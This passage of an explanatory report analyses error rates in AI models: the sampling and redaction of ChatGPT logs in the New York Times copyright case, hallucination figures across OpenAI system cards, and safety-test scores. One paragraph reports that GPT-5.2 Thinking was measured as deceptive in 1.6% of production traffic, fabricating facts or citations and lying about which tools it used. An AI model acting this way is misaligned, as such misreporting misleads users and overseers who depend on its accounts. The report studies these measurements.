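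### The comparison with Anthropic

Judge Wang's first order drew on *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a California case in which music publishers are suing the maker of Claude. That court had ordered Anthropic to produce a complete sample of 5 million prompt-output pairs. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered to hand over those pairs without filtering them for relevance, so the California judge never had to decide whether users' privacy should prevent the disclosure.

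The two samples are also counted in different units. A prompt-output pair is one message from a user and one reply, while each of OpenAI's 20 million records is a whole conversation. OpenAI estimated that its sample could contain up to 80 million pairs, according to *OpenAI slams court order*, and its expert later searched 95 million outputs. Counted in pairs, the New York sample is about 19 times as large as the Californian one, compared with four times as large by the headline numbers.

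The parties in *Concord* also disputed how many pairs they needed, and the court adopted a formula to settle the size. A standard formula for estimating a rare event is

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (e² × p)

where n is the number of records, p is the expected rate and e is the margin of error as a share of that rate. The answer depends heavily on p, which someone has to guess before seeing the data. For a margin of 20%, the New York publishers' estimates of 0.001% and 0.006% call for 9.6 million and 1.6 million conversations. The copying rate that OpenAI later reported is far lower, and measuring it with the same precision would take about 80 million. A sample of 5 million pairs, which may be adequate for a more common event, would contain only one or two copies at OpenAI's rate per output.

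### Conversations that users deleted

The sample excludes conversations that users deleted or held in a "Temporary Chat," which OpenAI doesn't keep, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The publishers allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, when it had a duty to preserve evidence. In January 2025 they asked for an order to stop the deletions, and Judge Wang issued one on May 13. She wrote in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (2025) that the publishers' latest letter suggested that a significant volume of conversations had been deleted. The share is blacked out in public filings.

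Deletion biases the rate only if the deleted conversations differ from the others. In an *Order* (2025) of May 16, Judge Wang described how they might. A user who had found a way to get Times articles through ChatGPT without paying might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. The remaining logs would then understate how often ChatGPT copies. OpenAI (2025) called it "entirely speculative" that deleted conversations were different. In June 2025, Judge Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). This was a reason to preserve the data, but it didn't establish how many such users there were.

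People presumably also delete conversations about their health, money or relationships, and those are unlikely to contain newspaper articles. If most deletions are of this kind, the surviving logs overstate the copying rate rather than understate it.

If users deleted a share d of all conversations, and copying was R times as common in the deleted conversations as in the remaining ones, the true rate is the measured rate multiplied by 1 − d + dR. The table gives this multiplier for invented values of d and R.

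| Share deleted | Deleted chats contain no copies | Copies twice as common | 10 times as common | 50 times as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.45 | 3.45 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.90 | 5.90 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 1.30 | 3.70 | 15.70 |

Even in the most extreme case, OpenAI's figure would rise to only about 0.002%, or one conversation in 53,000. The published rate could be badly wrong because of deletion, but verbatim copying would probably still be uncommon in ordinary use.

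The preservation order made the hypothesis testable, because OpenAI now had deleted conversations to compare with the others. OpenAI drafted a protocol for the test, the *Proposed Order Re Conversation Data Sampling* (2025). OpenAI would draw 5 million records from all conversations over one month in spring 2025, and another 5 million from only those that users had kept. The sample size came from the *Concord* formula. OpenAI would then search users' prompts for the publishers' names and web addresses and for the word "paywall", and compare the number of hits in the two samples.

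This design would have been weak. Suppose 10% of conversations were deleted, and those were twice as likely to mention a publisher as the ones kept. If 0.006% of the kept records matched a search term, the test would find about 300 hits in 5 million kept records and 330 in 5 million records from the full mix. Chance could produce a gap of nearly 50, so the test would probably miss a real difference. Comparing 5 million deleted records directly with 5 million kept ones would give about 600 hits against 300, too large a gap to attribute to chance. A search of prompts would also miss users who pasted in the opening of an article without naming the newspaper.

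The draft is unsigned, and the final protocol may have differed. OpenAI ran a comparison, but its results are blacked out in the publishers' public filing. The order to save deleted chats has since ended. The publishers can still access the deleted chats OpenAI had already saved, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI no longer forced to save deleted chats*, so someone could still count the copies in them.

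The publishers also allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all its API logs, which would prevent anyone from measuring past copying in products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. They also object that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations. Compression makes the conversations harder to search, but it doesn't bias a sample that OpenAI decompresses before the search.

### Replaced and redacted records

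Some of the conversations that the publishers had chosen were gone by the time OpenAI prepared the sample. In their sanctions motion of July 2026, the publishers allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations (5%) because of deletions and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". They describe the second group as another 5%, but it is 3.7% of the 20 million conversations in the sample. If the first group was close to a million, the total is nearer 9% than the 10% they claim.

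The first group gives some indication of how quickly logs disappear. The conversations were all from November 2024 or earlier, and about one in twenty disappeared in the months between OpenAI drawing up its list and producing the sample. More may have disappeared before the list was made. But the rate in those months may have been unusually high, because news of the lawsuit could have prompted people to clear their histories.

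The publishers say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. Losing those conversations would lower the measured rate of text copied from retrieved pages more than the rate of memorized text. The publishers' expert examined the size of the effect, but that part of the filing is blacked out. The replacements would have had a limited effect on the total count unless the missing conversations were very unusual. For the original sample to have contained 48 copies instead of 24, copying would have to be roughly ten times as common in the 2 million conversations that the publishers say OpenAI replaced as in the others.

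Redaction threatens a search for copied text more directly. OpenAI had warned in November 2025 that it would remove more information if it had to hand over every conversation. On December 15 it delivered the sample, in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. According to the publishers, Judge Wang said at a hearing in January that the redactions had made the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the end of fact discovery. The publishers say that even this version hides many of their names and web addresses.

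Redaction tools look for names, places and numbers, which are common in news articles. Masking a name in the middle of a copied passage interrupts the run of matching words, just as changing a word does, and would lower the measured copying rate. Masking outlet names would raise the measured rate among conversations about the publishers' work, because a search for "New York Times" would miss some of those conversations and make the denominator too small.

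The longest passages that OpenAI reported were 29 and 43 words. Those lengths fit two explanations equally well: redactions may have broken up longer copies, or ChatGPT may rarely copy more than a sentence or two. OpenAI could largely settle the question by running known Times articles through its redaction tool and checking what share of them its expert's search still finds. No public filing reports such a test.

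### The motion for sanctions

The publishers' most serious accusation is that OpenAI could search its logs all along. In May 2025 Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, told the court in a sworn statement that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content, and that building one would be slow and costly. After questioning him under oath in April 2026, the publishers alleged that his statement was false. They say an internal effort called Project Giraffe had built tools to search training data and strip personal details from conversations, and had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023. They also describe a second set of 10 million.

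If Project Giraffe measured copying in those conversations, OpenAI may have had an internal rate when it called regurgitation rare in January 2024. The public can't tell, because much of Monaco's testimony is blacked out (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI told the court that the Giraffe analysis and the publishers addressed different but closely related questions. It also said that the 78 million conversations came from the same pool as the sample, and that the publishers had been able to inspect them since April 2025.

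The extra logs may since have entered the evidence. According to OpenAI's September brief, the two sides' experts identified 68 alleged copies in 108 million conversations, which is the total of the three sets of 20, 78 and 10 million. If the 24 copies from the sample are among the 68, the other 88 million conversations contained 44, a rate of 0.00005%, which is less than half the rate in the sample. The rate may be lower because the two extra sets contain no web-search conversations, as the publishers say, or because the experts searched them less thoroughly. The experts don't seem to have found a higher rate of copying in the logs that the publishers accuse OpenAI of concealing.

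Judge Wang found that objections by OpenAI's lawyers had obstructed Monaco's first deposition, and she ordered a second one because he had been unprepared. In February 2026 she said there was still an issue about "how and whether" OpenAI had complied with her preservation order. The publishers' claims that OpenAI lied about its tools and knowingly destroyed evidence remain allegations.

The publishers want to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample but to keep using it themselves for limited purposes, such as showing how ChatGPT handles their articles. They also want OpenAI to pay their legal costs. The finding they seek about "substantial and systematic" regurgitation would be a penalty for OpenAI's conduct, and jurors would have to accept it whatever the true rate was.

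OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In July its spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of invading the privacy of people unconnected to the case, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its August reply to the motion, OpenAI said that it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence, and that the publishers wanted an "end run around proving their case", as summarized in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also argued that the motion relied on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterization of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). No ruling on the motion had appeared in public reports by early December 2026.

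## False statements: the error rate of GPT-5 on real ChatGPT questions

The publishers spent two years in court to get 20 million ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI can use such conversations at any time. In 2025 it used them to measure hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI published the results on August 7 in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). They are more informative to the public than most error rates because OpenAI tested the models on the kinds of questions that people really ask.

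GPT-5 was a group of models. A program called a router sent most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, which reasoned at length before replying. OpenAI compared these two models with the ones they replaced, GPT-4o and o3.

### How OpenAI counted the errors

OpenAI started from prompts that it describes as representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Each model answered them with browsing on, which is ChatGPT's default. Another language model with web access then extracted the factual claims from each reply, checked them and identified minor and major errors. OpenAI calculated the share of claims that were wrong and the share of replies with at least one major error.

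The first three columns of numbers come from the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in OpenAI's card. The last column is an estimate, explained below, of how many replies would contain at least one error if errors were independent.

| Model | Wrong claims | Correct claims per reply | Replies with a major error | Replies with any error (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
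| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 4.8% | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 22.0% | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 11.6% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 20.6% | 66% |

OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main had a 26% lower hallucination rate than GPT-4o and 44% fewer replies with a major error. Both numbers follow from the table, since 9.6% is 26% below 12.9% and 11.6% is 44% below 20.6%. The same calculation gives reductions of 65% and 78% for gpt-5-thinking relative to o3. A journalist could therefore correctly write that GPT-5 had cut errors by 26%, 44%, 65% or 78%, depending on the models compared and the unit used.

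Part of the difference between 26% and 44% arises because gpt-5-main's replies contained fewer claims, right or wrong, averaging about 6.5 compared with 7.8 for GPT-4o. Multiplying these counts by the error rates gives 0.63 wrong claims per reply for gpt-5-main and 1.01 for GPT-4o, a reduction of 38%. The remaining difference between 38% and 44% must arise because a smaller share of the errors were major or because the errors were concentrated in fewer replies.

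The error rate of ChatGPT as a whole would depend on how many questions the router sent to each model, so none of the four rates measures it. The chart also leaves out the smaller "mini" models that took over when users reached their usage limits. In its description of the test, OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it used. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error on 4.8% would be about 1.3 percentage points. Chance could easily explain the small gap between o3 and GPT-4o in a sample of that size, but not the gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3.

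### How far to trust the grader

To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge claims that the grader had extracted. Their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand, found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, and concluded that the grader was good enough to use.

The grader and the people disagreed on a quarter of the claims, which is a lot when the highest measured error rate is 12.9%. Suppose the claims were an ordinary sample and the grader marked 10% of them as wrong. Even if the people accepted all of those, that would explain only 10 of the 25 percentage points of disagreement. For the other 15, the people must have rejected claims that the grader accepted, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that the grader caught more errors. More likely, OpenAI chose a sample with an unusually large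 share of disputed or difficult claims. That is a sensible way to look for a grader's weaknesses, but it means the 75% agreement rate isn't the grader's accuracy on ordinary claims.

An outside checker would most want to know how often the grader rejects true claims, because these false alarms make both models look worse and the improvement between them look smaller. Suppose the grader caught every false claim but also rejected 3% of true ones. Correcting for those errors would lower gpt-5-thinking's rate from 4.5% to about 1.5%, and o3's from 12.7% to about 10%. The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking would then be 85% instead of 65%.

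If the grader missed half of every model's errors, every true error rate would be twice the reported one, and the percentage reductions would stay the same. But a better model's remaining errors may be subtler, and a grader that searches the web much as the model does could rely on the same bad page. If the grader therefore missed a larger share of the better model's errors, the reported improvement would be too large. The people in OpenAI's check judged only claims that the grader had extracted, so they couldn't find errors in sentences it had skipped.

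### From wrong claims to wrong replies

The average gpt-5-main reply had 5.9 correct claims, which were 90.4% of the total. That makes about 6.5 claims per reply. If each had an independent 9.6% chance of being wrong, the share of replies with at least one wrong claim would be

1 − (1 − 0.096)^6.5 ≈ 48%

OpenAI reported 11.6%, about a quarter of the estimate, because it counted only replies with a major error. The estimate is somewhat too high because it treats all replies as equally long, and their length surely varies.

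In its description, OpenAI doesn't explain how it separates minor errors from major ones. A reply that dates a court decision to 2011 instead of 2012 would probably satisfy someone who is curious about the case, but it might cause a lawyer to miss a deadline. This mistake could reasonably count as minor or major, and moving the cutoff would change the 11.6% figure even if the model's replies stayed the same.

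The clustering of errors also matters. If a model confuses two people with the same name, nearly everything it says about the person will be wrong. If errors were scattered at random, the 11.6% would mean that about one wrong claim in five was major. If every wrong claim was major, the replies in that 11.6% must have averaged more than five wrong claims each, out of six or seven claims. Some replies are that bad, but it's hard to believe that most of them were, so most wrong claims were probably minor.

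The share of gpt-5-main's replies with any error must lie between 11.6%, the share with a major error, and 63%. The upper limit follows from the average of 0.63 wrong claims per reply, and would be reached only if no reply contained more than one. For gpt-5-thinking, the same reasoning gives a range of 4.8% to 34%.

The rate for claims also depends on how finely the grader divides the text. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1868, won two Nobel Prizes" contains one error, since she was born in 1867. A grader that treats the sentence as one claim finds 100% of claims wrong, and a grader that splits it into birthplace, year and prizes finds 33%. A model can also lower its claim rate by padding its replies with easy facts. Neither effect changes the rate for replies, but a model can lower that rate by saying less or declining to answer. OpenAI's count of correct claims per reply helps guard against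 this, because the count would be low for a model that avoided errors by stating few facts.

### GPT-5 Thinking's second set of numbers

OpenAI repeated the measurement in December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes nearly the same method and concludes that GPT-5.2 Thinking performs on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The rates are in charts, and Lyubimova, a writer for the site Aigazine, reported them as follows.

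| Model | Card | Wrong claims | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Other sources support some of these numbers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), reports that 91.2% of GPT-5.1's answers with search were free of errors, so 8.8% contained errors. Mashable also took the 5.8% for GPT-5.2 from the card, in an article that techboyis (2025) reposted as *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less*. The December figures for GPT-5 Thinking come only from Lyubimova's report.

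If she is right, the same model's share of wrong claims fell by three-quarters between the two cards, while its share of replies with a major error rose by half. In the card's text, OpenAI doesn't explain the change and gives only its usual warning that older models' scores come from their latest versions.

In August, GPT-5 Thinking made about 0.34 wrong claims per reply, or seven for every reply with a major error. If its replies still contained about 7.5 claims in December, an error rate of 1.1% means only 0.08 wrong claims per reply, barely one for every reply with a major error. In that case, the grader must have stopped marking most minor errors. Alternatively, the grader may have begun to split replies into smaller claims. If the model still made 0.34 wrong claims per reply, a rate of 1.1% implies about 31 claims in each, four times as many as before.

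Neither change would raise the share of replies with a major error. Harder prompts, a grader that found more errors, or a lower bar for "major" could raise it. So could an updated model that wrote longer replies, because each reply would have more chances to contain a major error. OpenAI could narrow down the cause by publishing the number of claims per reply and running both versions of the grader on the same replies.

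Until then, comparing numbers from the two cards is misleading. GPT-5.2's error rate per claim, 0.8%, is 82% below the August rate for GPT-5 Thinking, but its error rate per reply, 5.8%, is 21% above the August rate. Within the December card, GPT-5.2's error rates are lower than GPT-5 Thinking's, by 27% per claim and 21% per reply.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI instead reported that responses with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5.1, which had done worse than GPT-5 Thinking. That figure applies only with search turned on. Without search, the share of answers with errors fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, a reduction of less than 6%. OpenAI ran these tests at the highest reasoning setting, which many users don't choose. It describes the remaining answers as "without errors", but GPT-5.1's 8.8% error rate with search matches the rate Lyubimova gives for replies with a *major*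 error. The label therefore probably means "without major errors", in which case some of those answers would contain smaller ones.

Mashable reported an "average hallucination rate" of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2, but did not state the unit. The 12.7% matches OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.1 replies without search, so all three are probably shares of replies. This gives GPT-5 Thinking five error rates on ChatGPT questions, from 1.1% to 16.8%, depending on the system card, the unit and whether the model could search the web.

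OpenAI also counts some invented facts as deception. In the December card, it reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic, based on programs that monitor the model's reasoning. The behaviors counted include fabricating facts or citations and lying about which tools the model had used. Honest mistakes presumably don't count, which may be why this rate is well below 5.8%.

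### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6: a return to difficult prompts

By May 2026, OpenAI had changed both the prompts and the severity threshold. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company used three sets of prompts:

- ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts
- conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions, which OpenAI calls "high stakes"

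It warns that the results don't show how common errors are in production. It also counts a reply as faulty if it contains any factual error, whereas the earlier cards required a major one. This removes the need to decide which errors are major, but the rates for replies can no longer be compared with the 2025 series.

OpenAI advertised 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on the conversations that users had flagged, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a site that collects evidence about public claims. A patient or a client can't work out from the 52.5% alone how often the model is wrong, because it could be a fall from 20% of claims to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%.

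Like OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, the flagged conversations also favor newer models, because they consist of older models' failures. Suppose an old model and a new model each get 10 of the same 100 questions wrong, including five that both get wrong. A test on the old model's 10 failures would make it seem that the new model had halved the error rate. How much this affects the 37.3% depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.3 Instant itself.

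OpenAI gave flagged conversations more prominence in its system cards for GPT-6. The hallucinations section of the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra has a single subsection, on performance in cases flagged by users. The same is true of *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October 7, and of *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. Such a test can show whether OpenAI is fixing known failures, but it can't replace the 2025 estimate of how often ordinary users get a false answer.

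In *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI nevertheless describes Astra's factuality as state-of-the-art. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, developers complained that it hallucinated more, according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). These complaints don't show what share of answers were wrong, so they could reflect more frequent errors, more users or higher expectations. Repeating the August 2025 measurement with the same prompts and grader for old and new models would provide much better evidence.

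### Tests where the model can decline to answer

Many published hallucination rates come from fixed lists of questions instead of real conversations. SimpleQA, for example, is a set of short factual questions with one right answer each. A model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or say that it doesn't know. OpenAI ran the test without web access.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses two small models to show why accuracy alone is a poor score. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, so o4-mini would rank higher on accuracy. But o4-mini got nearly all the other questions wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and was wrong on 26%. OpenAI argues that ranking models by accuracy encourages developers to build models that guess. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point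 if it guesses a date, and no chance if it says "I don't know".

An error rate avoids this problem only if the reader knows what the errors are divided by. With W for wrong answers, R for right ones and A for abstentions, three rates are in common use:

- W / (R + W + A), the share of all questions
- W / (R + W), the share of attempted answers
- W / (W + A), the share of questions that the model didn't answer correctly

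The next table applies them to the SimpleQA results in the August 2025 card.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted answers | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 5% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 0% | 46% | 46% | 100% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 7% | 47% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 4% | 52% | 54% | 93% |
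| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 58% | 31% | 74% | 35% |

The ranking of the models depends on the denominator. As a share of all questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini makes the fewest errors, but gpt-5-thinking makes the fewest as a share of attempted answers. The smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, answers only one question in nine correctly and gets three out of four attempted answers wrong, but it ranks second on two of the three measures because it abstains so often.

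OpenAI describes SimpleQA in the card as a measure of accuracy for attempted answers, but the rates it reports are shares of all questions. Counting all questions instead of only attempted ones lowers the error rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini from 54% to 26%, though it barely changes the rate for gpt-5-thinking.

The best denominator depends on the purpose. Someone who has received an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, which is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly show whether a model abstains when it doesn't know the answer, but this rate can rise as the model learns more. If the model learns the answers to questions on which it used to abstain, A shrinks while W stays the same, so the rate goes up.

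As a remedy, OpenAI proposes penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, out of 100. Under this rule, guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A larger penalty would raise that threshold, which might suit legal questions better than trivia.

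gpt-5-thinking's error rate on SimpleQA is 40%, about nine times the 4.5% that OpenAI found on ChatGPT prompts. SimpleQA's questions are harder, the model can't search, and each answer contains a single fact that must be right. But public tests don't always give higher rates than production traffic. OpenAI also used FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people, and LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts. o3 graded both tests by listing the claims in each reply, checking them online in batches of ten, and marking each as true, false or unsure.

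On FActScore, which asks about notable people, gpt-5-thinking got 1.0% of claims wrong with browsing, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. That is less than a quarter of its rate on ChatGPT prompts, many of which ask about things that are harder to look up. Without browsing, its FActScore error rate was 3.7% and the worst model's was 37.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. A company that connects a model to its own software without a search tool is therefore likely to see a higher error rate than those measured on ChatGPT prompts.

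### Measurements by outsiders

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's production test without the prompts, but they can ask their own questions. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests factual knowledge without web search. Its main score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. GPT-5.2 scored −4, down from +2 for GPT-5.1, as the blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. In the same month, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 gave 30% fewer responses with errors. OpenAI's own test found very little improvement without search, however, which reduces the conflict between the two results. OpenAI's number is more relevant to people who use ChatGPT with search, and AA-Omniscience is more relevant to developers who use the model without it.

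The same test also produces a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *Bigger models are not the way*, a blog post by arrowtsx (2026), quotes rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and concludes that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2. That comparison ignores how many questions each model answered correctly. If GPT-5.5 answered 60% of questions correctly and GLM-5.2 20% (invented figures, though GPT-5.5 did have the highest accuracy on the test), GPT-5.5 would be wrong on 34% of all questions and GLM-5.2 on 22%, a ratio of 1.5. GPT-5.5 would also get a smaller share of its attempted answers wrong, 36% compared with 53%. The 86% is still a weakness, because it means that GPT-5.5 rarely declines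 to answer when it doesn't have the correct answer.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of replies. This figure includes missing or misleading sources, opinion presented as fact and lack of context, though it is often quoted as an error rate. Journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of replies and major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20%.

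The broadcasters' 20% is the closest counterpart to OpenAI's rate for replies with a major error, which was 20.6% for GPT-4o. The match may be a coincidence, because the broadcasters combined four products and asked only about news, where facts change quickly and outdated articles can lead to wrong answers. They collected the replies in May and June 2025, before GPT-5 came out. Their graders were professionals judging work in their own field and may have been stricter than OpenAI's grader about what counts as major.

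In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, when it could browse, had a hallucination rate below 1% on prompts in each of five fields: current events and news, business research, finance and tax, law, and academic essays. This is probably a share of claims, since GPT-5.2's overall rate was 0.8% for claims and 5.8% for replies, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the broadcasters' 20%, which is a share of replies. If news followed the same pattern, a rate just under 1% of claims would correspond to a major error in about 7% of replies. That would still be a large improvement on 20%, but the broadcasters would have to put their questions to the newer model and grade the replies themselves to find out how much of it is real.

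## Harmful replies and wrongful refusals: the safety scores in system cards

A model rarely gives a harmful reply unless someone asks for something harmful, and few users do. Developers therefore collect harmful requests into test sets and publish the share that a model handles safely. Factual errors can occur in answer to almost any question, so developers can count them by sampling ordinary conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

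### How OpenAI scores a reply

OpenAI sorts its test conversations into categories such as hate, extremism, gore and sexual content. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and a second language model grades the reply against OpenAI's policy for that category. The score, called "not_unsafe", is the share of replies without disallowed content. In May 2026 OpenAI reported a gore score of 0.703 for GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast ChatGPT model, so the grader found disallowed content in 29.7% of the model's replies to the gore conversations.

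A reply passes if it contains nothing that the policy forbids, so needless refusals and useless answers pass too.

OpenAI's older test set, the Standard evaluations, became uninformative once new models passed nearly all of it. If two models score 0.995 and 0.997 on 1,000 prompts, only two replies separate them. OpenAI now reports results on its Production Benchmarks, which it modeled on difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these benchmarks around cases its existing models handled badly. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored at least 0.982 on every test with images, but between 0.653 and 0.933 on the eleven established categories of the Production Benchmarks.

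OpenAI has kept changing the measure. By May 2026, it had merged its harassment and hate categories and renamed "violence" to "gore". In September, it reported GPT-6 Astra's "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI warns readers not to compare these scores with those in earlier cards.

OpenAI doesn't state how many conversations are in each category, but the scores suggest possible numbers. The four models in the GPT-5.5 Instant card scored 0.844, 0.766, 0.867 and 0.703 on gore, which would fit 108, 98, 111 and 90 passes out of 128 conversations. Their extremism scores of 1.000, 0.981, 1.000 and 0.943 would fit zero, one, zero and three failures out of 53. If those are the real sizes, a few replies can move a score by several points.

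OpenAI marks a change as statistically significant if it passes McNemar's test, which considers only the conversations where exactly one of two models failed. If GPT-5.5 Instant failed three extremism conversations that its predecessor passed, and the reverse never happened, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided in 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of cases. OpenAI therefore doesn't treat the drop in the extremism score from 1.000 to 0.943 as a real change. The drop in the gore score, where failures rose from 17 to 38 of 128, did count as significant, as did a smaller drop on sexual content.

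OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 Instant was comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant in the other six categories, but testing small categories one at a time can miss a broad decline. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower in six of the eight categories, and its average failure rate across all eight was 14.3%, compared with 9.9% for GPT-5.3 Instant. The way OpenAI chose the prompts probably doesn't explain the decline, because if it had picked them from GPT-5.3 Instant's failures, the newer model should have looked better.

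### Why hard prompts can mislead in both directions

A test built from difficult cases makes a model look much worse than it is in ordinary use. When OpenAI added a mental-health category in October 2025, the version of GPT-5 that people had been using since August scored 0.273. This means that nearly three-quarters of its replies to the test's difficult cases broke OpenAI's rules, not that nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies to distressed users did.

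The 29.7% failure rate on gore isn't enough to calculate how often ChatGPT fails in use either, without knowing how many real conversations resemble the test conversations. If one in 10,000 does, failures of this kind would occur in 0.003% of all conversations. If one in 100 does, the rate would be 0.3%. OpenAI also runs the test without the filters used in ChatGPT. It adds a safeguard in production to stop graphic sexual content from reaching users, so the model fails more often on such content than the product does.

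Selected prompts can also make a model look better than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers voice models released in July, compares new and old models on two kinds of prompt. Some came from recordings users had agreed to share. OpenAI generated the others from its policies and converted them to speech. The table gives the share of failed replies from the smaller of the two new models and from the model it replaced.

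| Category and prompts | Old mini model | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, real users | 3% | 5% |
| Sexual content, synthetic | 15% | 5% |
| Illicit behavior, real users | 40% | 6% |
| Illicit behavior, synthetic | 37% | 3% |

On synthetic prompts about sexual content, the new model failed a third as often as the old one. On real prompts, it did no better and perhaps slightly worse, though OpenAI found that difference statistically insignificant. On illicit behavior, the new model failed twice as often with real users' prompts as with synthetic ones. OpenAI suggests, plausibly, that this is because real users are more ambiguous, have longer conversations and keep trying to steer the model. A model that has learned to recognize clearly dangerous requests can still handle ambiguous ones badly.

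The table also shows that selection affected some categories more than others. OpenAI built the real-user sets around cases where the old voice models had given less than ideal replies, yet the old mini model passed 97% of the sexual-content prompts. This is possible because a reply can be less than ideal without breaking a rule, and a model doesn't answer the same way every time. The old mini model failed 40% of the illicit-behavior prompts, so selection was much stronger there. No single correction would therefore turn these scores into rates in actual use.

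When OpenAI tests a new model on prompts it collected before the model existed, the prompts don't target that model's own weaknesses. The same is true of the factual errors that users flagged in older models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every category. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on LessWrong, finds that the model still has much room to improve only on gore. The prompts that were hard for earlier models are evidently no longer hard for Astra. If OpenAI builds its next set of prompts around Astra's failures, Astra's scores will fall even though the model hasn't changed.

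### How Anthropic and xAI measure harmful replies

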